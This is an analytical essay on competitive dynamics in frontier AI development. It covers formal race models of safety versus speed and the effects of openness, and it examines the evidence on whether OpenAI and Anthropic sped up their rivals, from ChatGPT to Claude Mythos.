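*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

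A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
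- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everybody knows everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

(Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.)

These rules lead to the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
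|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead might be about to win, and cutting corners would endanger that win. With private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With full knowledge, where teams also know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. More knowledge is usually more dangerous, but the third row shows that full knowledge is safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little.

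The leader's rule follows from what the second team could gain by overtaking. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* can be at most Δ/*e*. With enmity at 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 can have up to a 50% chance of success without giving the second team a reason to overtake, while one with a lead of 0.1 can have only 10%.

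Armstrong and colleagues varied what teams know about one another's capability, not whether they share methods. But their formula also applies to shared methods, because a method that helps the second team catch up reduces the leader's lead, Δ. Sharing can also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.4 and enmity is 1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If sharing a discovery cuts its lead to 0.3 but halves the enmity, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The model cannot predict how much sharing a discovery would reduce enmity.

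### A smaller lead leaves less time for caution

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) used verbal arguments rather than equations to examine what happens when labs release their code and ideas. Progress might slow if a rule forced every lab to be open, because labs would lose some of the profits that pay for research. But it would probably speed up if a single lab chose to be more open, because the others would gain its ideas and still have their own incentives to do research. Openness would help safety work less than other work, because researchers are likely to share much of their safety work anyway.

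Bostrom thought this effect on speed would be modest, and worried more that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier. Suppose the leading lab has built a very powerful system and needs another six months to make it controllable. If it is a year ahead, it can do the work and keep its lead, but if it is only three months ahead, it has to skip some of the work or let a possibly less careful lab overtake it. It faces the same choice if the controls would make its system a hundred times slower.

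A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards. If each competitor independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten.

His objections don't apply equally to all kinds of openness:

- **Safety techniques and risk analysis.** He considers sharing them "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else.
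- **Goals, values and governance.** He generally welcomes openness about them, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush.
- **Capabilities and forecasts.** Openness helps governments and the public prepare, but may intensify the race.
- **Science and code.** The danger depends on timing. Ideas published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

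A lab could therefore publish freely at first and stop later. But if it keeps that option, its early openness is not a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and making that promise was one of the main reasons to be open. The exemption for safety techniques is also hard to apply. RLHF, for example, began as safety research but helped make chatbots a commercial success.

Openness has safety advantages too. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, so outside critics may help safety research more than capabilities research. Openness also reduces the chance that a small group will control advanced AI. Bostrom still concluded that closer competition was an important drawback of openness, because it takes away a leader's option to pause.

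### When a laggard catches up

A close race isn't always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states developing a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. Before then, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

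The main symbols are:

- δ₀, the chance that deploying a state's most powerful version causes a disaster
- δ₁, the smaller chance of disaster if it deploys a version one level weaker
- σ₁, the chance that deploying a level-1 version has no decisive result, so that the race continues
- *e*, the cost of losing, when a disaster costs each state 1 and winning costs nothing

Suppose both states are at level 2. A state that waits for level 3 has an even chance of losing, so waiting costs it *e*/2 on average. If it deploys a level-1 version now, it ends the race with probability 1 − σ₁, but causes a disaster with probability δ₁. Deploying pays if

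(1 − σ₁) × *e*/2 > δ₁

If enmity is too low to meet this condition, both states wait for full mastery and nobody causes a disaster. With somewhat more enmity, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A laggard at level 1 does not deploy because its technology is too risky and too unlikely to win, but once it reaches level 2, both states deploy.

At high levels of enmity, catching up can make the race safer. A desperate laggard will deploy crude technology while still behind if that gives it a reasonable chance of winning. The leader may then rush too, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a laggard using level-1 technology at the limit of its knowledge runs an 11% risk of disaster each time (δ₀). If it catches up, it can deploy something equally capable at a 1% risk (δ₁).

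Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader doesn't want to be caught cheating, but one who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. A leak can therefore be harmful if it gives a hopeless competitor a slim chance, and helpful if it lets one who is slightly behind draw level. Few leaders could tell which kind of rival they were helping. Stafford and colleagues recommend trying to reduce enmity, because doing so never increases risk in their model.

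It also challenges Bostrom's exemption for safety research. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states behave cautiously when deploying their most powerful technology carries a risk above about 20%, but they always deploy it when the risk is below about 17%. A small safety improvement that takes the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely, while larger improvements reduce the danger. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce risk substantially.

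### Three labs and a common speed limit

In these three papers, competitors mostly choose how many precautions to take or when to deploy. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs' research effort instead. The model's "takeoff period" starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a share *x* for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

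At any moment the danger of catastrophe per month is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and *F*′ is how fast it is rising. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a system of that capability, and *k*(*F*) is the extra danger from training a stronger one. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, and e is about 2.718. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces later danger by almost two thirds. Adding up λ over the period gives the total hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

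Slower research gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means more months of living with dangerous systems. Gan defines *V* as the reduction in *H* from one more month of delay. Racing labs settle where

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

and labs under a common rule settle where *V* = *r*. The symbol *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. The share of the industry's value that goes to the winner is π, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

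With three labs, *r* at 0.25% and π at one half, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Under a common rule, 0.25% is enough. The gap has two causes. A catastrophe at one lab would destroy the value of all three, but a lab deciding alone counts only its own loss. That lab also improves its chance of winning by going faster, while a common rule leaves each lab's chances unchanged.

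| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Knowledge that lets a fourth lab reach the frontier therefore speeds up the other three as well.

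The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of what real labs will do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then chose κ so that the model produced that figure. The 69 months is a result that depends on those choices. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed race.

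Gan also left out the labs' income from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs would find it much harder to cut research to 0.06% of their computing power, because they would lose the revenue that better models bring in. But he also counted only the labs' own losses from a catastrophe. A government that counted everyone's losses might want to go even slower.

In this model, making safety research 25% more productive leads labs to race harder, as in the states' race. If labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power used for capabilities research to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Because the chance still falls, this result supports Bostrom's exemption for safety techniques better than the weapons model does.

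### If every lab published everything

Gan's most surprising result concerns publication. He supposed that every lab publishes each capability finding at once, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. A lab can no longer gain a lead, because each discovery helps its rivals as much as itself. Each lab's research also moves everybody's frontier, so no lab can treat the added danger as mostly somebody else's. Lab *n*'s payoff becomes

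e^(−*H*(*z*)) × e^(−*rT*(*z*)) × (*B* + Π/*N*)

where *z* is the labs' average research share, *T*(*z*) is the length of the takeoff period, Π is the winner's prize and *B* is what each surviving lab keeps regardless of who wins. Nothing in the last bracket depends on speed. Each lab therefore wants the same pace as the industry as a whole, and *V* falls to *r*, as it does under the common rule.

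This is an extreme version of Bostrom's point that compulsory openness could slow progress by removing the rewards for research. The slowdown happens only if labs cut back on research in response. Suppose three labs pooled their findings but kept spending half their computing power on capabilities research, with no duplicated work. Together they would do three times as much research as one lab, and the takeoff period would shorten from 18 months to about 12 and a half under Gan's formula for arrival dates.

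Real publication also differs from this ideal in ways that restore the race:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start on each finding. In the model, a lead of that length against two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 38%, so speed pays again.
- **Secrets.** If labs publish some findings and keep others, they can still get ahead with the ones they keep.
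- **Foreign readers.** Gan's labs are all in one country. A lab abroad could read everything, publish nothing and add its own discoveries, which would put it ahead of the labs that published. They would then have a reason to speed up or to stop publishing.

A careful lab that publishes while its rivals stay silent is in the same position as the labs with a foreign reader. It gives up its lead and gets no findings in return, so Gan's result is not reassuring for it.

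### One lab slows down alone

If publishing alone doesn't slow the race, a careful lab could try slowing its own research. Gan calculated what happens if one of his three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction that would come from limiting all three labs to 0.06%. A milder cut achieves a similar share. If the lab cuts its research to 10%, its rivals go to 46%, and the reduction is 30% of what a common rule at 10% would achieve.

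Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab. In the model, each lab contributes a third of the danger when they all race at the same pace, so removing nearly all of one lab's share would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61% even if nobody reacted. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only another four points. If the lab that slows down was already safer than the others, its restraint removes less danger than it does in the model. Rivals also might not slow down at all. For small changes near an even race, Gan finds that they slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as *B* and speed up if it is less. His baseline with three labs is exactly on the boundary.

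In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of that research.

Anthropic tried a little unilateral restraint that autumn. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says it was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted it.

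The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Progress is delayed much less than training because Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, so the company could still look for better methods to use in January.

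Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff period. It would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

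Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop. The six-week delay does look like a very weak way to slow the field. But better security could matter a great deal if it prevents a careless rival from stealing the model, and none of these estimates of lost time include that benefit. The estimates also aren't independent, because Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Gan took his 18 months from the same group.

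### Why the models disagree

Competitors have different choices in each model. *Racing to the Precipice* does not model time, so a team whose lead shrinks can't wait for better safety methods and can only take fewer precautions. Stafford's states can wait until the technology is safe, so a laggard that catches up has a reason to wait. Gan's labs can slow down, but their safety spending is fixed, so they can't cut testing to go faster. Real labs can take fewer precautions, wait or slow down. Dated records of their testing, release plans and computing budgets would show which they choose when a competitor gets close, and embedded evaluators may be able to see them.

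The models also differ on who takes the risks. With full information, Armstrong and colleagues expect the danger to come from a leader with a small lead, while Stafford and colleagues expect it to come from a desperate laggard when enmity is high. The Future of Life Institute gives followers lower safety grades than leaders, but that may be because followers have fewer safety staff. Following one lab as it catches up would be more informative. If it tests its models more carefully once it is level with the leader, that would support the idea that closing a gap can make a race safer.

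Nobody has measured how much being first is worth. If it matters half as much as Gan assumed, the racing labs in his model spend 8% of their computing power on capabilities research instead of 50% and take 29 months instead of 18. Researchers could learn something about the value of being first from how many customers switch when a competitor releases a better AI model, and how many come back.

Finally, knowing how capable a rival is may help or harm, depending on whether the labs are trying to cooperate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cannot make agreements, so a team that knows its rivals' capabilities mostly learns when to cut corners. Gan summarises a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Labs that want to agree on a speed limit need to know whether the others are keeping to it, and they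 can disclose what their models can do without publishing how they built them.

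## Have OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the rivals they worried about?

In Gan's model, a fourth lab at the frontier makes the other three race much harder. OpenAI entered the real race in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, partly because their founders didn't trust the people already in it. According to the Barrington Hills Observer (2023), "each schism created more competition" as a series of founders quarrelled and left to start their own labs, each believing that they alone had the morals and skill to keep AI from endangering humanity.

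Competition clearly followed, but whether the rivals would otherwise have been slower is harder to show and differs from one episode to the next.

### Someone other than Google

In 2015 the worry was Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. That May, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly keep developing AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote it before he had OpenAI to defend, so it is better evidence of his motives than most of what he has said since.

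OpenAI didn't trouble Google much until it began building large language models. Dario Amodei, who also oversaw safety research at OpenAI, was one of the people pushing hardest to make them larger. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers called a model large if it needed a few dozen. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the biggest model it could as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would have time to work on safety before rivals caught up.

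The lead didn't last. OpenAI offered outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and DeepMind had a better model by December.

According to Hao, GPT-3 impressed researchers at other companies more than it impressed their bosses. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their chips and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and didn't get them. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu became more interested in large models but treated them as one project among many.

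Hao concludes that no other company or investor put unqualified sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. That may be true of the largest sums, but by April 2022 Google had trained a model about three times the size of GPT-3, and so had Microsoft and Nvidia, working together. The leading companies were already scaling up before ChatGPT, though few of them were selling the results to the public.

### What ChatGPT set off

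OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it internally as a "low key research preview", according to the Barrington Hills Observer. Three large companies released something of their own within four months.

| Company | What it did | Days after ChatGPT | What it already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Announced Bard | 68 | LaMDA, a chatbot it had shown in 2021 |
| Meta | Released LLaMA | 86 | About five months of work on the model |
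| Baidu | Launched Ernie Bot | 106 | Its own language models since 2019 |

ChatGPT can't have started any of these projects. LLaMA is the clearest case. Meta's researchers wrote that they had used their chips for about five months to develop it, so they must have begun around September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Rivals also learned little about training methods from ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already described nearly the same method in its InstructGPT paper in March 2022.

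Rivals learned that the public badly wanted a chatbot, and Google also had to fear for its search business. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google had declared a "code red". In an internal presentation described by the newspaper, Google proposed a faster route through safety review and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. In February, the first advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

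Google's managers wrote the presentation at the time, for their own staff, so it is about the best evidence there is that a lab founded to be careful made a rival less careful. It also suggests this happened through competitive pressure, without leaked secrets. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was trying to create that pressure. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

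From a safety point of view, ChatGPT may have done more harm by prompting people to start new rivals than by speeding up existing ones. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have the three lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and all three were founded between March and July 2023. Moonshot was also founded in March 2023. ChatGPT showed investors what a huge model could be good for. Before that, a Chinese researcher told Hao, no team in China could have raised $1 billion to build one without a clear vision of its use.

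ChatGPT explains the timing and funding of these companies better than it explains their ambitions, because the founders had other reasons to start them. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had been buying AI chips for years. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI long before, and Mistral's founders had worked on language models at DeepMind and Meta.

None of this settles how much sooner everything happened. Some critics of OpenAI guess that a product like ChatGPT would otherwise have taken at least a few more years, but they offer no calculation, and the guess is hard to reconcile with the chatbots that already existed. Google was letting a limited number of people try LaMDA by the summer of 2022, the start-up Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public in September, and Anthropic had Claude.

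### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the start-up's roughly 50 staff were in awe of what they had built, and releasing it could have brought Amodei, the chief executive, fame and fortune. He chose to continue internal safety testing instead. He later said on a podcast that he had feared a release would "kick off an arms race", NDTV reported.

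Nobody seriously disputes that Anthropic held the model back. The evidence for its motive is mainly Amodei's later recollection, although Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it didn't want to speed up capabilities and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them.

Despite the restraint, Anthropic's project may have sped up OpenAI's release of a chatbot. OpenAI was working on its own chat assistant, and Inside Retail cites four people familiar with the matter as saying that the company had considered launching it in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one of the four recalled.

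OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until then to release its chatbot, rumours about an unreleased Anthropic product brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. The record contains few other estimates in months that are based on a method.

The number is uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI may have considered the date without planning for it, and it might have moved sooner for some other reason. The four sources were remembering events that had since become famous. A February 2023 New York Times article gave a similar account, in which OpenAI's executives worried that unnamed rivals would release chatbots first, but the same people may have spoken to both outlets. Still, the story is specific and fits OpenAI's hurried launch of the product.

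If it is true, Anthropic sped up OpenAI through competitive pressure, not through a spillover of technical knowledge. Altman would have been reacting to the news that another company was close. OpenAI had its own models and training methods, and its co-founder John Schulman had already been working on a chat interface.

Whether Anthropic slowed or hastened the boom depends on the comparison. If it had released Claude in August 2022 and Claude had caught on as ChatGPT did, the boom would have started about three months earlier, so holding Claude back delayed it. (With 50 employees, Anthropic might not have managed to serve millions of users, in which case the delay was shorter or nonexistent.) If Anthropic had never existed and OpenAI had launched its assistant with GPT-4, the boom would have started three and a half months later, so Anthropic hastened it despite its restraint. The company's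 defenders usually have the first comparison in mind, while people who wish nobody had founded it usually have the second.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, and Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He was right that Anthropic didn't launch the product. He was less certain about the decision. He told Perrigo he suspected it was right but "it's not totally clear-cut".

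### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Many people in the safety community took this to mean that Anthropic had a policy of staying close enough to the frontier to do useful safety research without pushing it forward.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company had committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei at some length in October 2022. As Branwen remembered it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only the second-best and wait for somebody else to release a better model before catching up.

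The two versions differ slightly, because a company could keep to Branwen's while training the world's most powerful model, as long as it kept the model to itself.

Anthropic employees have since replied that the company never explicitly committed to not advancing the state of the art. One wrote that before joining, they had the impression only that Anthropic would think carefully about releases. Others agreed that staying behind had roughly been the strategy for a while, but not a promise.

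The written record supports the employees on the narrow point, since nobody has produced a published statement in which Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier. In its 2023 essay on safety, Anthropic said it must make every effort not to let safety research speed up "the deployment of dangerous technologies". In the next sentence, it warned against letting caution leave the most careful researchers far behind the frontier. The essay therefore describes a trade-off without committing Anthropic to either side.

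At about the same time, however, Anthropic was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than any then in existence, according to a funding pitch TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Defenders point out that a company can lead without releasing anything, or pull ahead of newcomers without overtaking OpenAI. Those readings are possible, but an investor would more naturally have understood that Anthropic meant to win.

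So Amodei probably described an intention that he held at the time and that his listeners took as a commitment. The difference matters to people who gave money or took jobs because of what he said. It matters less to whether Anthropic sped up its rivals, which depends more on whether the company moved the frontier. The first real test of that came in March 2024.

### Claude 3

The largest Claude 3 model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on the tests Anthropic chose to publish. Perrigo calls it "by some measures the most capable" system then available to the public. Critics took the launch as proof that Anthropic had abandoned its old policy.

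Others thought Anthropic had barely advanced the state of the art. It had compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4's scores, which were a year old, and a newer GPT-4 did better than Claude 3 on some of the same tests. The improvements were small except on one set of very difficult science questions, and OpenAI very likely had better models in development.

In late March, Claude 3 overtook GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 on 9 April and was back in first place within days. Although this looks like a response to Claude 3, an April update was due anyway, since OpenAI had also updated GPT-4 in November and January, before Claude 3 came out. Showing that Claude 3 hastened the April update would require OpenAI's internal release plans from February, before the launch.

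Anthropic didn't publish how it had trained Claude 3, so rivals could learn little about its methods from the release. The model's main effect may have been on customers. Businesses that wanted the best model had gone to OpenAI almost by default, but after Claude 3 came out in March 2024, OpenAI had to worry about losing them.

### Mythos and Fable

By 2026 Anthropic was often in the lead, and it tried for the second time to hold back a model. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build cyberattacks, only to trusted defenders. Two months later it released Fable, a version with more safeguards, to everyone. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. That fits the two-month gap if he was counting from when the company first had the model, which the public couldn't see.

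Anthropic tried to keep Claude quiet in 2022, but it announced Mythos publicly and explained why the model was dangerous. Defenders needed the warning, but rivals also learned from it that a model with such dangerous capabilities was now possible. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for cynics who regard such statements as marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell does advertise it, even if the warning is sincere.

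Restricting access to Mythos kept rivals from distilling it, since they would have had to query the model. Until June, any effect the announcement had on them therefore came almost entirely from showing what was possible.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have needed Anthropic's demonstration. In the same month, it released GPT-5.5, which was also strong in cybersecurity, and it can't have trained such a model in the few weeks after the announcement. Z.ai is a more plausible case, since it had five months to react before its GLM-5.3 could build similar attacks, but only Z.ai knows whether it changed its plans in April.

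Rivals could also save a great deal of time by paying for a strong model to write their training code and run their experiments. This isn't a knowledge spillover in the usual sense, since the rival pays for the help and learns no secret. Anthropic evidently saw a risk here, because it built safeguards into Fable 5 that limited its help with developing frontier models. The company argued that this "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", Fortune (2026) reported. Users were angry that they couldn't tell when the limits applied. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible.

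### The case against Anthropic

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His critics think the effect is large and that Anthropic has gained too little in return.

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the late summer of 2026, rising to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier, helping China through distillation, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

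The evidence for these claims varies widely. Anthropic's models are clear evidence that it has pushed the frontier. Distillation is also documented, though mostly by Anthropic itself. But the Chinese developers it accused could have trained on ChatGPT's answers instead, and OpenAI says some people did. So Anthropic helped them only to the extent that Claude was better to learn from than the next-best model. For coding, that difference may well have been large.

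Zarkesh offers no documents for the third claim. It is plausible, and Zarkesh is worth listening to, having talked with hundreds of people in the industry since leaving. But OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that it wanted to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it would surely have had that ambition without Anthropic. Stronger evidence would be an OpenAI or Google budget that changed after an Anthropic release.

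The letter is more persuasive about how a careful company talks itself into racing. Zarkesh recounts that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, though this account is second-hand because it predates Zarkesh's arrival. Later the company aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The reasoning at each step was that Anthropic would do more good than its competitors if it were ahead. Zarkesh points out that this reasoning gives staff an incentive to think badly of their competitors, because the more trustworthy OpenAI looks, the harder it is to justify racing against it.

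Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave a similar description. In posts quoted by South First, Coxon wrote that people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they don't believe anyone else will act responsibly. Matching accounts from two former employees are decent evidence of the mood inside a company, but they don't show how fast Google would have moved otherwise.

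In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) criticises Anthropic's plan rather than its motives. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and "burn" its lead on safety research. It would then complete the work and use the result for some decisive act to end the danger. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by the time it pauses. If so, the company will have sped up the race for years to gain a few weeks of safety work. Nobody can check the forecast yet, but Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

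Since 2025, some other critics have argued that Anthropic's founders were moderate accelerationists from the beginning, and that starting the company was the second time they had sped up AI development. The first was at OpenAI, where they scaled up GPT-3 and published the scaling laws, which pointed competitors towards the same approach. They then left and founded another company that had to raise billions of dollars to keep up.

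The founders and their allies favored scaling early partly to avoid a "hardware overhang". If chips pile up while researchers hold back, somebody can later use them all at once, and capabilities will jump before anyone is ready. Paul Christiano has said that in hindsight he thinks the effect was real. Critics answer that companies buy more chips when they find a use for them, and chipmakers then build more, so scaling early adds to the stock of chips as well as using it up. The growth of the chip industry since ChatGPT supports the critics, at least for the years after 2022.

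Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. Four concerned speed: the company had its own chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a model that led 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business in a reply that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They are, but competitive pressure comes from ordinary business. OpenAI's managers have to respond to a competitor with that much computing power whether or not its founders mean well.

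### The case for Anthropic

The oldest defence is Altman's argument from 2015 that somebody would build advanced AI anyway. This explains the research well, since several companies were scaling up by 2021 and labs have repeatedly reached similar results within months of each other. It explains the commercial race less well, because Google had a chatbot for more than a year and didn't release it to the general public until competition from OpenAI pushed it to.

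This argument also gets weaker as more people use it. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has said that his critics are wrong to think AI would have arrived much later without his investments. He may well be right about his own money, but he accepts that the criticism is fair if one treats his choice as a policy that many similar people follow at once. The race gains many investors and engineers if every worried one joins because they think it will go on without them.

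So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that someone who builds a dangerous technology because they can't stop it and can do it more safely has an even greater duty to try to change the situation. Anthropic would say that it has tried.

A second defence is that Anthropic has leaked less to rivals than its critics suppose. Reasoning models are the best example. Anthropic released its first one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's o1 preview and a month after DeepSeek published its paper on R1. What rivals had learned by then about training models to reason didn't come from an Anthropic product or paper, though staff could have talked without outsiders knowing. Anthropic also let users read most of Claude's reasoning at first, which OpenAI had refused to do, but by then anyone could read R1's for free. This defence answers the charge of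 spillover well, but not the charge of competitive pressure, which doesn't depend on leaks.

Amodei relies most on a third argument, the race to the top. He told Calvin that it is "hugely more effective" from the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. He also listed decisions from the past year that had cost Anthropic money, including adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and supporting SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. CA23 is critical of Anthropic but grants that commercial success has been extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

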